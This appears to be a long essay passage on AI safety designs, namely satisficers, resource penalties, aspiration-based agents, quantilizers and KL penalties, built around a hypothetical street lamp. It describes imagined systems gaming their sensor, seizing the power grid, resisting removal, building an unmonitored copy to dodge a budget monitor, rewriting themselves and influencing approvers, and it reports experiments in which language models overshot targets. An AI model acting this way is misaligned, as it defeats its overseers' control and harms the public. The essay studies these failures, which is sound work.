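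A cheap plan can also be disproportionate or useless. Suppose the lamp learns about the corner through a light sensor, and it covers the sensor with a small box containing a bulb that gives exactly 15 lux. The box costs a few coins, harms almost nothing and produces a perfect reading day and night, but the corner stays dark. Like the falconers' shooting examination, the plan fails on suitability because it contributes nothing to the aim. Under an objective that scores the sensor's reading, the box would rank above all five plans, and a penalty for using resources would only widen its lead. A plan can also use few of the system's own resources and still do great harm to others. Seizing the grid might take a capable system a few minutes of computing, while the city would bear nearly all of the harm.

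An obedient response can also be disproportionate. Soares's broom does what Mickey's program tells it to do, and the house floods. A lamp that removes the sun may be following its instructions exactly. An order can also demand too little. Suppose the city switches the lamp off to save electricity while an ambulance crew is treating someone beneath it. Leaving the lamp off has almost no physical impact, costs nothing and obeys the order, but it is disproportionate because it risks a life to save a few pence. *Oakes* requires evidence of what would follow from not imposing a limit as well as from imposing it. This matters because constitutional review usually starts from the government's interference, which can make doing nothing seem to need no defence.

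Whether the lamp should disobey is a separate question. A designer may sensibly prefer a lamp that always accepts the off switch, because a machine that overrides people whenever it judges their orders disproportionate will sometimes judge badly. The designer would then want obedience as well as proportion, and the city would remain responsible for giving a better order.

### Who decides about the shade

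Nearly everyone would reject the fifth plan and accept the lamp at night. The shade is harder to judge because it almost doubles the share of hours on target but makes the pavement gloomy and kills some plants. A stallholder on a hot corner might welcome it, though a gardener might hate it.

Part of the disagreement is about the aim. If the light is meant to help people see their way, the lamp already provides it at night, and a shade that cuts noon light to 20 lux is unsuitable because it makes seeing harder. If the corner houses an exhibit that daylight would damage, the shade may be necessary. The target is 10 to 20 lux in both cases, so we can't tell from the number alone whether the shade is sensible. According to the Department of Justice, Canadian courts guard against a similar confusion by refusing to accept a description of the chosen means as a law's objective.

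Even people who agree on the aim may weigh the plants differently. In *K.R.J.*, all the judges applied the same test to the same two restrictions and agreed on everything until they reached the question of balance. The majority upheld one restriction, Justice Abella would have upheld neither, and Justice Brown would have upheld both. Armstrong nevertheless welcomes the court's attention to balance because it brings the value judgements into the open. The public can read the court's reasons and argue with them. If a lamp put up the shade because 0.98 is more than 0.50, the public would have no such reasons to examine.

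Arbital suggests that a system could at least use an impact measure to decide when to ask its operators for approval. The system would list the large effects of its plan in order of size, and the operators would say which ones they accept. The gardener would still depend on the operators to take the plants into account. The entry also warns that a system that needs approval may have an incentive to influence the people who approve its plans.

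To do this weighing itself, the lamp would need a value for everything its plans might damage, and nobody knows how to specify all those values. Designers try to avoid needing them. They can limit the goal, so that an extreme plan brings no extra gain, limit the optimisation, so that the system does not pursue every small gain that remains, or penalise impact, which gives the system a rough measure of a plan's effects. The engineer in the lamp thread began by limiting the goal.

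## Goals with a limit: bands, thresholds, deadlines and resource prices

The engineer first loosened the target in the lamp's goal, and how much that helps depends on the kind of target. An exact level is the worst choice. The light would never stay at exactly 15 lux for a whole hour, so a designer would have to score how close it came on average, and a system can always bring it a little closer. A full moon adds up to 0.3 lux, or 2 per cent of the target. The lamp could dim itself to compensate, but a cloud crossing the moon would still cause small errors, so a maximiser with an exact target has a reason to act against the moon as well as the sun.

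With a target band of 10 to 20 lux, moonlight is no longer a problem, but sunlight still is. If the target is a floor of 10 lux with no upper limit, or a band that includes all daylight, sunlight helps. Suppose the lamp fails in a fraction *f* of the hours in which the corner depends on it. With the sun in place, the corner depends on the lamp only at night, so it misses the target *f*/2 of the time, compared with *f* without the sun. If *f* is 2 per cent, the lamp scores 0.99 with the sun and 0.98 without it.

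The floor does less to stop a maximiser from seizing the power grid. If seizing the grid cuts *f* to 0.1 per cent, the score rises from 0.99 to 0.9995, a gain of some 416 hours over five years, so a maximiser would do it. A floor also allows too much light. Ten bulbs are safer than one because nine can burn out and the light will still meet the floor, and the score includes no penalty for dazzling the neighbours.

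A designer might therefore keep the band of 10 to 20 lux but apply it only after dark. This works if the score is the *share* of dark hours on target. If the score is the *number* of dark hours on target, the system again has a reason to block the sun, because permanent darkness would double the number of hours that can count.

### Good enough

A threshold limits the score the system has to reach without changing the target. The economist Herbert Simon used the word *satisfice* in 1956 for settling on an option that is good enough instead of looking for the best one. A satisficing lamp with a threshold of 0.95 accepts the shade, which scores 0.98. It also accepts seizing the grid, at 0.999, and removing the sun, at 0.9999. Unlike a maximiser, the lamp has no reason to prefer these extreme plans, but the threshold doesn't give it a reason to avoid them either.

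Such a lamp's behavior depends on how it chooses among acceptable plans, which the definition doesn't specify. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* gives one formal version, in which the satisficer picks an acceptable plan at random, with equal chances. The lamp would then choose one of the two extreme plans two times out of three. A satisficer could instead take the first acceptable plan its search finds. If the search starts with the cheapest plans, it will stop at the shade, but the grid's safety then depends on the search order.

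A threshold set too high, such as 0.99, rules out the shade and leaves only extreme plans. To set a safe threshold, a designer has to know roughly what the mild plans can achieve, and a storm or a new planning rule could change that after the lamp is running.

A satisficer can accept an extreme plan with a lower chance of success than a maximiser would require. Suppose a failed attempt to remove the sun leaves no hours on target. The maximiser would prefer the attempt to the grid only if its chance of success were above 99.91 per cent, while the satisficer would find it acceptable once that chance reached 0.95 / 0.9999, or about 95.01 per cent.

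Capping the score, which is easily confused with setting a threshold, leaves the problem of Soares's broom unsolved. In a chapter of Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), someone asks an AI for exactly one million paperclips. Extra paperclips bring no reward, but the AI keeps checking its count because it may have hallucinated the whole batch. *Superintelligence 12*, a reading guide to the chapter, classes a ten-paperclip version of this case as "infrastructure profusion", in which an AI turns most resources into infrastructure for some goal at people's expense.

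A threshold on the *expected* score avoids the endless checking. Stuart Armstrong's *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011) describes a satisficer that values each paperclip equally and has a target of nine. Once it is 90 per cent sure that it has made ten, its expected score is 0.9 × 10 = 9, so it can stop. A maximiser with a capped score would keep counting. Similarly, if the lamp's score were 1 when the corner is on target for at least 95 per cent of the hours and 0 otherwise, a maximiser would try to make a score of 1 as certain as possible, and control of the grid would help.

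A commenter on Armstrong's post pointed out a weakness in using the expected score. A satisficer with a target of nine paperclips would accept a 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ chance of making 10¹⁰¹ of them, because the expected number is ten, even though it would almost certainly make none. The lamp is less exposed to such gambles because its score cannot exceed 1.

### A satisficer that rewrites itself

Stuart Armstrong's post makes the kind of argument against satisficers that the engineer had not yet seen. It applies to satisficers that can change their own code. The first step is that a maximiser's expected score is at least as high as that of an otherwise equal satisficer with the same goal, because a maximiser always makes the decision with the highest expected score and a satisficer sometimes does not. There is an exception if other agents punish maximisers.

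A satisficer with a difficult task can therefore reach its threshold by rewriting itself as a maximiser and leaving the difficult part to its successor. This is easier than doing the task itself if the strategy is complicated and the rewriting is simple. Armstrong concluded that, unless designers ban such rewriting very carefully, people should assume satisficers are as likely to be dangerous as maximisers.

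Several commenters asked why a satisficer would rewrite itself as a maximiser if it could reach its threshold by acting like one without changing its code. A commenter called BruceyB answered with an example set in a game show. Sally is a satisficer with a target of nine paperclips. A coin toss decides whether she goes home with eight or moves on to the final round, where the host offers her nine and, if she refuses, ten. Sally knows that she would accept the nine because it meets her target, so her expected winnings before the toss are ½ × 8 + ½ × 9 = 8.5, which is below the target. A maximiser would refuse the nine and take the ten, for an expected ½ × 8 + ½ × 10 = 9, so Sally can meet her target only by becoming a maximiser before the toss.

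Sally has this problem because she chooses one move at a time. A satisficer that commits to a whole strategy in advance would plan to refuse the nine and would not need to rewrite anything. Armstrong took this as further support for his argument, since such a satisficer already behaves like a maximiser in this game. A commenter noted that the two still differ when several strategies meet the threshold, because the satisficer can use its original rule to choose among them.

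The argument supports a weaker claim than the post's title. Rewriting itself as a maximiser is only one acceptable act for a satisficer, and a commenter asked why a system already above its threshold would do it. The lamp with a threshold of 0.95 can meet it by putting up a shade. It has to become a maximiser only if no other available plan meets the threshold. The argument does show that a self-modifying satisficer has an extra dangerous plan among its acceptable ones, and that this plan is often simple. Banning changes to its own code would not be enough, because the system could build a separate maximiser, which might keep acting after the satisficer had met its threshold.

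Another commenter wanted to put the threshold inside the objective, so that the score stops rising at nine paperclips. Such a system would gain nothing by becoming a maximiser. Armstrong replied that it already is one, with a bounded objective, and the two agreed that their disagreement was about terminology. Armstrong also said he had tried to design a satisficer that would keep its expected score above the threshold in future. That system would blind itself or switch itself off on reaching the threshold, because an expected score cannot fall if no new information arrives. In 2015 he wrote a series of posts on the subject, including "Satisficers' undefined behaviour" and "Defining a limited satisficer", which are listed in the LessWrong index *Satisficer*.

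### Thresholds and power

A satisficer may also have incentives to stay on and keep its options open, as Turner, Smith and colleagues proved for optimal agents. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, by Alexander Turner and Prasad Tadepalli, works through a small case from Pac-Man. The player can die at once, reach a cherry or reach an apple, and a utility function gives these outcomes the values 10, 5 and 0 in some order. The satisficer picks at random among the outcomes that meet its threshold of 3.

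There are six ways to assign the values. In two of them, death is worth 0, so the satisficer always survives. In the other four, death is one of the two acceptable outcomes, and the satisficer survives half the time. No assignment makes death more likely than survival. By the general theorem, if one set of outcomes contains *n* copies of another, at least *n* times as many shuffles of the values make a satisficer more likely to choose from the larger set as make it more likely to choose from the smaller one. The theorem applies only when shuffling leaves the whole list of options unchanged.

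Turner and Tadepalli show the same tendency in a system that picks its final outcome at random and in one that tries to get the lowest score, so the result does not prove that satisficers have a drive for control. The tendency requires only that more outcomes are open to a player who stays alive and that the system is retargetable. A system that always makes the same choice is not retargetable, and neither is a learning algorithm too weak to find the alternatives. For example, one well-known algorithm never gets out of the first room of the game Montezuma's Revenge, so a reward placed outside that room cannot lead it there.

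Thorstad, in *What power seeking theorems do not show*, challenges the way the leading arguments that AI systems will seek power rely on instrumental convergence. The lesson for the lamp is that a satisficer's behavior depends on which plans are acceptable. If a hundred plans reach 0.95 and ninety of them involve preventing removal, a satisficer that picks at random will prevent removal nine times out of ten, even though its threshold does not require it.

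### Five years and a price

The engineer called the proposed lamp a satisficer, but its goal was a formula to maximise:

score = F(light at the detectors) − G(resources used)

F is highest across the serviceable part of the band and falls off smoothly on either side. It accumulates for only five years, because the engineer expected people to re-evaluate the system then. G rises with the resources the system uses, and each further unit raises G by at least as much as the one before.

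The deadline removes the system's reason to stockpile the universe's energy for a trillion years of street lighting. A 100-watt lamp that burns every night for five years needs about 2,200 kilowatt-hours. A trillion years of lighting would take 200 billion times as much, but the system has no use for the extra energy. It also has less reason to resist the lamp's removal as the deadline approaches. If the city takes the lamp down a year before the deadline, the street loses 4,380 hours of light, but if it does so a week before, the loss is only 84 hours.

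The engineer accepted that the lamp would resist early removal, reasoning that such a removal was more likely to be hostile than authorised. That is a questionable choice for a machine people may want to switch off. A deadline can also create other problems. If the lamp gets no credit after the fifth year, it has no incentive to leave the street in good condition. And if its score adds up hours until a clock shows that five years have passed, it can collect more hours by stopping the clock.

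The price on resources separates the shade from the grid. The following table uses invented costs and, for simplicity, the same price of 0.01 for every unit. F is still the share of hours in the band of 10 to 20 lux.

| Plan | F | Units used | G | F − G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lamp never lit | 0.01 | 0 | 0 | 0.01 |
| Lamp lit at night | 0.50 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.49 |
| Lamp plus a daytime shade | 0.98 | 3 | 0.03 | 0.95 |
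| The same, plus seizing the power grid and preventing removal | 0.999 | 10,000 | 100 | about −99 |
| Removing the sun | 0.9999 | 10²⁰ | 10¹⁸ | about −10¹⁸ |

A maximiser with this score puts up the shade. It would reject the grid even if success were certain, because the extra light is not worth the resources. The engineer pointed out that thinking about asteroids also uses resources, so the system stops thinking about them once it expects no countermeasure to be worth what it would use.

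The result depends on the assumption that seizing the grid uses 10,000 units. If it used fewer than 4.9, it would score higher than the shade, because 0.999 − 0.01 × units would be more than 0.95. The engineer's rising price does not fix this, because it mainly penalizes plans that use many units. Suppose G is 0.001 times the square of the units used. The shade then scores 0.98 − 0.009 = 0.971, and seizing the grid still scores higher if it uses fewer than about 5.3 units.

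### The price of removing a star

The sun is the easy case for a resource price. To disperse it, a system would have to supply enough energy to pull its matter apart against gravity. For a ball of uniform density, this *binding energy* is

3 × gravitational constant × mass² / (5 × radius)

For a mass of 2.0 × 10³⁰ kilograms and a radius of 7.0 × 10⁸ metres, the energy required is about 2.3 × 10⁴¹ joules. The sun radiates 3.8 × 10²⁶ joules a second, so this is about 19 million years of its output. The real sun is much denser at the centre, which raises the figure, while its own heat would supply part of the energy. With both corrections, the total is still tens of millions of years of output.

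Suppose one unit in the table is the electricity the lamp uses at night over five years, about 8 billion joules. Dispersing the sun would then take about 3 × 10³¹ units, far more than the invented figure of 10²⁰. At a price of 0.01 per unit, the plan would have to use fewer than 5 units to beat the shade. Even if a designer set the price a billion billion times too low, the shade would still score better than dispersing the sun.

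If the system can attack the grid by breaking into the control room from an ordinary computer that draws 500 watts for a week, the intrusion adds 84 kilowatt-hours, or about 0.04 units. Together, the shade and the attack use 3.04 units and score about 0.969, which beats the shade alone. The designer could raise the price to 0.3. The lamp at night then scores 0.20, against about 0.09 for the shade with the attack and 0.08 for the shade alone. That protects the grid, but the system no longer chooses the shade either, and the designer would have to know beforehand how little energy the intrusion needed.

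The resource price does not prevent the system from putting a lit box over the sensor either. If F depends only on the sensor's reading and the box uses 1 unit, this plan scores 1 − 0.01 = 0.99, more than any plan in the table. The engineer had anticipated this and proposed several detectors around the corner and an F that allows for blocked or broken ones. With six detectors, the system would need six boxes, which would use 6 units and score 0.94, just below the shade's score. But if all six detectors send their readings down one wire, the system can tamper with the wire using only 1 unit.

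### Getting around the budget

A commenter in the lamp thread described a more ambitious way for the system to avoid the resource price. The system makes itself more intelligent, earns money on the stock market and buys a generator, so that its thinking no longer incurs that price. It then takes over the world to protect the generators it has fitted to all the lamps. If an internal monitor measures its resource use, the system first builds a copy of itself without the monitor.

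The engineer replied that "resources used" meant all resources directed at the goal, wherever they came from. Money earned on the stock market counts when the system spends it, so earning more does not help unless the money buys light cheaply enough. The commenter found this plausible, provided the count also included resources used by a copy of the system that ignored the budget and hid its activities from the original.

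The engineer admitted that it is hard to define "resources directed towards this goal" in terms a machine can use, but argued that an AI able to make and carry out such plans has to reason about causes, so somebody must already have solved the problem by then. This is the weakest part of the defence. A system that builds a copy can probably predict what resources the copy will use, but its score falls by that amount only if the designers' definition includes them. If G covers only what passes through the lamp's own meter, the system can predict that the copy will use a power station and still record zero resource use. Penalties on changes in a system's abilities have a similar problem with helpers.

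The design also depends on what counts as a resource. The engineer suggested available free energy, the energy that can do useful work, because people who worry about AI already assume that a system could measure and maximise it. Under that definition, losing the plants under the shade, the city's control of its electricity or the neighbours' trust counts as using resources only if the loss takes energy. The engineer acknowledged that the system would need correct prices and might be able to tamper with them.

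### Aiming for a range

All the designs so far, apart from the satisficer, still maximise something. Jobst Heitzig of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research and his collaborators have tried to do without maximisation. *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer and colleagues, 2024) describes an agent that receives several measurements of the world and an *aspiration set*, the range of expected totals that its user would accept. In one example, the agent must buy ten pieces of fruit, in any mix of apples and oranges, for at most a euro each. It has no reason to pay as little as possible or to buy an eleventh piece.

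The agent plans one step at a time. It uses a few reference policies to work out a range of expected totals that it can still reach. It then picks a candidate action using any rule the designer chooses, along with other actions that would bring the expected total back if the candidate moved that total outside the aspiration set. It draws one of these actions at random, with probabilities that make the candidate as likely as possible while keeping the expected total inside the set. It then sets a new aspiration that it can reach from its new state.

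Dima and colleagues prove that this procedure always fulfils an aspiration within reach of the reference policies. The proof assumes that the world has a finite number of states, that no state recurs, and that the agent can observe the current state and knows the probability of every transition. A street corner meets none of these conditions exactly, but the group reports that early experiments with learned policies look promising when there is a single measurement.

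Part of Armstrong's argument fails if the aspiration has an upper limit. If Sally aspired to an expected 8.4 to 8.6 paperclips, becoming a maximiser would give her nine, which is too many. An agent that starts with only a lower limit is at first a kind of satisficer, but its aspiration may narrow over time and gain an upper limit. It then avoids maximising in more situations than a satisficer would.

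Limiting the score, however, doesn't limit the lamp system's effects. Suppose the aspiration is an expected share of 0.74. The system can flip a fair coin between the lamp at night (0.50) and the shade (0.98), which averages 0.74. It can also reach that average by removing the sun with a probability of about 74 per cent and otherwise leaving the lamp unlit. Even guaranteeing that every run falls within a range would not prevent the system from removing the sun. With a range of 0.95 to 0.98, it could do so and then switch the lamp off for 2 per cent of the time.

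The designer can add measurements to the aspiration. A limit of 20 on the expected number of people who lose control of their electricity would rule out taking over the grid, but only if the designer thought to include it. For harms that nobody has listed, Dima and colleagues suggest using the agent's freedom in choosing its candidate action to apply general safety criteria. One is *disordering potential*, roughly how unpredictable the agent could make the future if it malfunctioned or tried to. A lamp that controls a city's power supply could cause a great deal of disorder, so this criterion would count against taking over the grid even if the lamp aimed to run it well. Another criterion measures how far the agent departs from a default way of acting, such as one learned by watching people do similar tasks.

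The group advises against optimising any of these criteria outright, since that would bring back the problem the group is trying to avoid. It prefers to make safer-looking actions more likely while leaving the choice partly to chance, because an action drawn at random is unlikely to be harmful in some special way. Quantilizers are designed around a similar idea.

### Language models with a target range

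A band or an aspiration set limits a system only if the system keeps to it. *BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) tested whether language models keep to a band given as a plain-language instruction. Researchers often assume that language models are safer than agents trained to maximise a reward, because the models predict text and do not persistently optimise anything. *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes* (Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta) investigates whether the runaway behaviour familiar from reward-maximising agents still matters for language models.

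The tests used two small models, GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, with ten runs of 100 steps for each model and task. In the task closest to the street-lamp example, the model had to keep a quantity near a target. At every step, the quantity rose or fell at random, and the model chose how much to consume. Consuming raised the quantity, so when it was too high, the right response was to consume nothing and wait. Both models mostly managed this, and their rare failures showed no runaway pattern.

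Problems appeared when the model had to manage two such quantities, each with a target of 100. The two were independent, so this amounted to doing the same task twice. In one run, GPT-4o mini kept both close to their targets for about 40 steps. It then consumed more and more of the second even though that quantity was already too high, and by step 96 it was 232 above its target. In the most extreme run, the model raised its consumption of the second in increments of five, with a few interruptions, from 15 at step 31 to 325 at step 99. That quantity ended 10,978 above its target. The first stayed within about ten of its target because the model kept topping it up when it ran low.

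In another task, the models had to build up two quantities with diminishing returns, so a balance between them was worth more than a large amount of one. In one run, Claude 3.5 Haiku started with a fairly even split but had abandoned the second quantity by step 11, and finished with 1,076 of one and 154 of the other. An explicit hint to keep a balance improved performance, but some runs still failed. In one, GPT-4o mini finished with 125 of one quantity and 1,105 of the other.

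Pihlakas and Kuriakose selected the runs behind these figures to illustrate the failures, and report no overall failure rates. Much more capable models have since replaced both models they tested. The results therefore show that the failures occurred, but are little evidence of how common they were or whether current models share them.

The cause is also uncertain. Pihlakas and Kuriakose say the failures systematically resemble runaway optimisers. They hypothesise that the models may fall back on maximising when they are unsure, or that a model may increasingly copy the pattern of its own recent answers. The most extreme run seems to fit the copying hypothesis better, because the model worked its way up to 325 in steps of five, as it would if it were continuing a number series. A system trying to make the quantity as large as possible would have no reason to go up in steps of five.

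On either explanation, the failure differs from the lamp's. The lamp's objective stays the same for five years, and the danger comes from the actions that best achieve it. A language model given a band in its instructions can describe it correctly and follow it for 40 steps, but its next answer may still depend more on the last few answers than on the band.

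## Limiting how hard a system optimises

A designer can also leave the goal unchanged and limit how hard the system searches for the best plan. Arbital's *Mild optimization* gives the example of an AI asked to paint one car pink. The AI paints one car and stops, because it has no drive to pursue tiny improvements in its score. A satisficer may do the same, but it may just as easily accept an extreme plan. Mild optimisation requires a rule that makes extreme plans unlikely even when they score well.

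Such a rule is useful because the highest-ranked plans tend to be extreme. Most ways of lighting a corner score moderately well and disturb very little. To gain the last fraction of a per cent, a plan usually has to remove obstacles that ordinary plans leave in place, or exploit a mistake in how the designer measured success. This is an example of *Goodhart's law*, the principle that a measure stops being a good one when people make it their target. The share of hours on target is a fair way to compare ordinary plans for a lamp, but it fails when one of the plans is to remove the sun.

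*Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of a large heap of apples, one of which is rotten. Someone who takes an apple at random will almost certainly get a good one. Someone who searches as hard as possible for the best apple may end up with the rotten one, if the features that make an apple look best are also associated with rot.

Arbital recommends mild optimisation even for systems that have an impact penalty. A maximiser would try to reduce its measured impact to exactly zero, which could expose any subtle flaw in the measure. A milder system would be less likely to expose one.

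### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, then a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a rule of this kind in *Quantilizers* (2016). A *quantilizer* chooses a plan in four steps:

1. It starts from a *base distribution*, which gives every plan a probability, such as how often a human would choose it.
2. It ranks the plans by expected score.
3. It goes down the ranking from the top and collects plans until their base probabilities add up to a chosen fraction *q*. If the last plan would take the total above *q*, it counts only the part that fits.
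4. It picks one of the collected plans at random, in proportion to the probabilities it has counted.

With *q* = 0.1, the system picks at random from the best tenth of what people would do. With *q* = 1, it imitates them. As *q* approaches zero, it turns into a maximiser restricted to plans people might choose.

The rule limits harm that the designer has not thought of. Let D(a) be the probability of plan a under the base distribution, Q(a) its probability under the quantilizer, and c(a) any harm from the plan that the objective leaves out. The harm may be zero but not negative. The last step divides the counted probabilities by *q*, so Q(a) is never more than D(a)/*q*. Multiplying both sides by c(a) and adding up over all plans gives

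expected cost of the quantilizer = Σ Q(a) c(a) ≤ Σ D(a) c(a) / *q* = (1/*q*) × expected cost of the base distribution

MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announces Taylor's work, explains that a quantilizer picking from the top 10 per cent has at most 10 times the expected cost of the base distribution, and one picking from the top 1 per cent has at most 100 times. The proof uses no information about the cost function c, so the designer does not need to list everything that could go wrong.

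No rule that gives this guarantee for every possible non-negative cost has a higher expected score than a quantilizer. The guarantee means that no plan *a* can have a probability above D(a)/*q*, because all the harm might come from that one plan. Within these limits, the expected score is highest when the best plan gets as much probability as its limit permits, then the next best, and so on until the probabilities add up to 1. A quantilizer assigns probabilities in this way.

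Taylor's rule also partly answers Armstrong's argument that a satisficer might turn itself into a maximiser, because a quantilizer has no threshold to reach. If people running a street lamp would build a maximiser to do it in one case in a million, a quantilizer with *q* = 0.1 would do so in at most one case in 100,000. How low that limit is depends on whose behaviour the base distribution describes. Arbital points out that a sufficiently advanced human might eventually get lazy and build an AI to do the work.

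### The lamp as a quantilizer

Suppose engineers would leave the lamp unlit in 10 per cent of cases, light it at night in 80 per cent, add a shade in 9.99 per cent and seize the grid in 0.01 per cent. They would practically never remove the sun. The table shows what the system does for different values of *q*.

| *q* | Never lit | Lit at night | Shade | Grid seized | Expected share of hours on target |
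|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (same as the engineers) | 10% | 80% | 9.99% | 0.01% | 0.499 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 80% | 19.98% | 0.02% | 0.596 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 99.9% | 0.1% | 0.9800 |
| 0.01 | 0 | 0 | 99% | 1% | 0.9802 |
| 0.0001 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100% | 0.999 |

With *q* = 0.1, the system builds the shade 99.9 per cent of the time and seizes the grid 0.1 per cent of the time, ten times as often as the engineers would. Reducing *q* to 0.01 gains only about seven and a half hours of correct lighting over five years but makes a seizure ten times as likely again. With *q* = 0.0001, the top 0.01 per cent of plans that people might choose are all seizures of the grid, so the quantilizer behaves like a maximiser that could not remove the sun.

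Whether a 0.1 per cent chance is tolerable depends on the damage and on how many such systems there are. Suppose a seizure does £1 million of damage that the city can repair. The expected damage is £100 if the engineers choose the plan and £1,000 if the quantilizer does. A city might reasonably accept the extra £900 of expected damage in return for about 21,000 more hours of correct lighting at the corner.

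The risk is much less acceptable if a thousand corners each have their own quantilizer. The chance that at least one seizes the grid is about 63 per cent, compared with about 10 per cent if engineers choose every plan. A single seizure may be enough to leave the city without control of its electricity.

The guarantee also offers little protection when the harm is enormous, because it only limits the risk to a multiple of the risk under the base distribution. The engineers cannot remove the sun, so here the risk is zero under both. But if they had even a one in a billion chance of doing so, the quantilizer could have a one in 100 million chance. Removing the sun would kill all 8 billion people on Earth, so the expected number of deaths would be 80.

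### What the guarantee depends on

A quantilizer is safe only if dangerous plans are already rare in its base distribution, and *Embedded Agency* asks where trusted distributions come from. Even a neutral-looking distribution can be a very bad choice. If all five lamp plans are equally likely, a quantilizer with *q* = 0.2 always removes the sun. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* includes quantilizers with a uniform base distribution among the decision rules it analyses.

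The quantilizer's guarantee also requires a plan's hidden effects to be harmful or neutral. According to MIRI, Taylor showed that quantilizers do badly when ordinary actions tend to have either very high or very low expected utility. To see why, suppose every lamp lit at night does 1 unit of good that the score leaves out, perhaps by deterring burglars, and every shade does 8 units of harm. The engineers light lamps eight times as often as they build shades, so the good and the harm almost cancel out. The quantilizer builds shades nearly every time, so it does the harm with almost none of the good. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, proves that if hidden effects can be good or bad without limit, only exact imitation of the demonstrators has a guarantee.

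Carey also tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with misleading scores. A robot was supposed to hop forward but was scored on how far it leaned. A car was supposed to finish quickly but was scored on moving to the right. In a pinball game, the system could earn points by trapping the ball between two bumpers, which Carey did not want. Systems trained to maximise the score exploited these flaws. The quantilizers learned to copy only the best-scoring human demonstrations, and they beat the maximisers on all three tasks by Carey's own measure of good performance.

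Quantilizers did less well against systems that copied all the demonstrations. The quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 clearly beat imitation at hopping, but quantilizers did somewhat worse on the other two tasks, including pinball, the only task for which the theory gives a guarantee. A shortage of data may be part of the reason, since a tenth of the 380 recorded pinball games is only 38. The paper's abstract reports that quantilization outperforms the baselines, which is more favourable than these results.

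Another objection is that the best plan may be missing from the base distribution. Suppose a harmless new design would keep the corner on target for 0.999 of the hours, but engineers would think of it only once in a million cases. A quantilizer with *q* = 0.1 would choose it at most once in 100,000 cases. The rule can't distinguish a brilliant plan from a disastrous one if both are equally rare and score equally well. Arbital adds that a good long-term future may be very improbable given how things stand now, in which case a quantilizer would tend to fall short of it. MIRI acknowledges that avoiding unconventional strategies reduces the benefits of advanced AI as well as the risks. This matters little for a street lamp, because the shade is already good enough, but it could matter a great deal for a disease that nobody knows how to cure.

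The guarantee also weakens when a system makes many choices. If it quantilizes each of *n* choices separately, the probability of a particular sequence can be up to (1/*q*)ⁿ times what it is under the base distribution. Suppose that seizing the grid takes six steps, such as requesting a password or installing a remote switch, and that engineers take each step in one job in ten for innocent reasons. If they take the steps independently, all six occur in one job in a million. But if each step slightly improves the lighting, a system that picks from the top tenth at every step is certain to take all six and seize the grid.

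Harm from single steps does not grow in this way, since its total is still at most ten times the engineers' total. The danger comes from combinations of steps, and a designer can avoid it by quantilizing once over complete five-year plans, which limits the chance of the six-step seizure to one in 100,000. The designer then needs a base distribution over complete plans, and the system has to evaluate enough of them to know which are in the top tenth.

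These difficulties help explain why LessWrong's index page *Quantilization* describes the quantilizer as more of a theoretical tool than a practical design. In a discussion in the newsletter of the research organisation Forethought, a reply about risk-averse AI likewise describes how to train a quantilizer as an open problem.

### Keeping a language model close to its starting point

*Quantilizers and Generative Models* suggests a language model or other generative model as a natural source of plans, but doubts that quantilizing then adds much safety. A model trained on human text can produce many plans like those people write, and a separate program can score them. In *best-of-n sampling*, the system draws *n* plans and uses the one with the highest score. If D is the base distribution, each draw produces plan *a* with probability D(*a*), so the chance that at least one draw produces it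 is at most *n* × D(*a*). The expected harm is therefore at most *n* times that of a single draw from D.

Best-of-10 thus has the same guarantee as a quantilizer with *q* = 0.1, but it usually scores lower. In the lamp example, it seizes the grid about 0.1 per cent of the time and chooses the shade 65 per cent of the time. In the other 35 per cent of cases, none of the ten draws includes a shade, so it chooses the lamp at night. This lowers its expected score to 0.81, compared with 0.98 for the quantilizer.

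Developers more often change the model itself. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, they train a reward model on people's judgements and then train the language model to earn a high reward. To stop it drifting too far, they subtract a penalty based on the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*, which measures how far the new model's probabilities P have moved from the base model's probabilities D:

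KL(P‖D) = Σ P(a) log (P(a) / D(a))

KL is measured in *nats* when it is calculated with natural logarithms. Training aims to maximise the expected reward minus β × KL, where β is the weight of the penalty. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the optimal policy, which multiplies the base probability of each answer by exp(reward / β) and then rescales the results to add up to 1.

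For a quantilizer, P(a)/D(a) is never more than 1/*q*, so its KL divergence is at most log(1/*q*), or 2.3 nats for *q* = 0.1. A KL limit does not cap this ratio for each action, because it restricts only the average of the ratio's logarithm. Under a limit of 2.3 nats, a policy could still seize the grid about 32 per cent of the time.

Whether it would do so depends on the size of the rewards. With the lamp's scores as rewards and β = 0.1, the best policy seizes the grid about 0.11 per cent of the time, close to the quantilizer's figure. But suppose a faulty meter gives the seizure a score of 3. The formula then multiplies the seizure's base probability by e³⁰, about 10 trillion, and the system seizes the grid almost every time. The quantilizer would still seize it only 0.1 per cent of the time, because it uses only the order of the scores.

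### Rare errors with very large rewards

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) show in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that a KL penalty can fail when such errors in the reward are *heavy-tailed*, meaning that extreme values become rarer more slowly than under any exponential curve. They treat the reward as the sum of an answer's true value and an error. When the error is heavy-tailed, a policy can earn an arbitrarily high average reward with almost no KL divergence, while its answers are worth no more than the base model's.

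To do this, the policy imitates the base model nearly all the time and occasionally gives an answer whose reward is far too high because of an error. Suppose the chance of a reward above *t* is 1/*t*³. Raising the chance of a reward above 1,000 from one in a billion to 1 per cent adds about 10 to the average reward and uses about 0.15 nats. Raising the chance of a reward above a million to one in 100,000 adds just as much but uses only about 0.0003 nats. If the distribution were not heavy-tailed, with a chance of e⁻ᵗ of a reward above *t*, either change would use about 10 nats.

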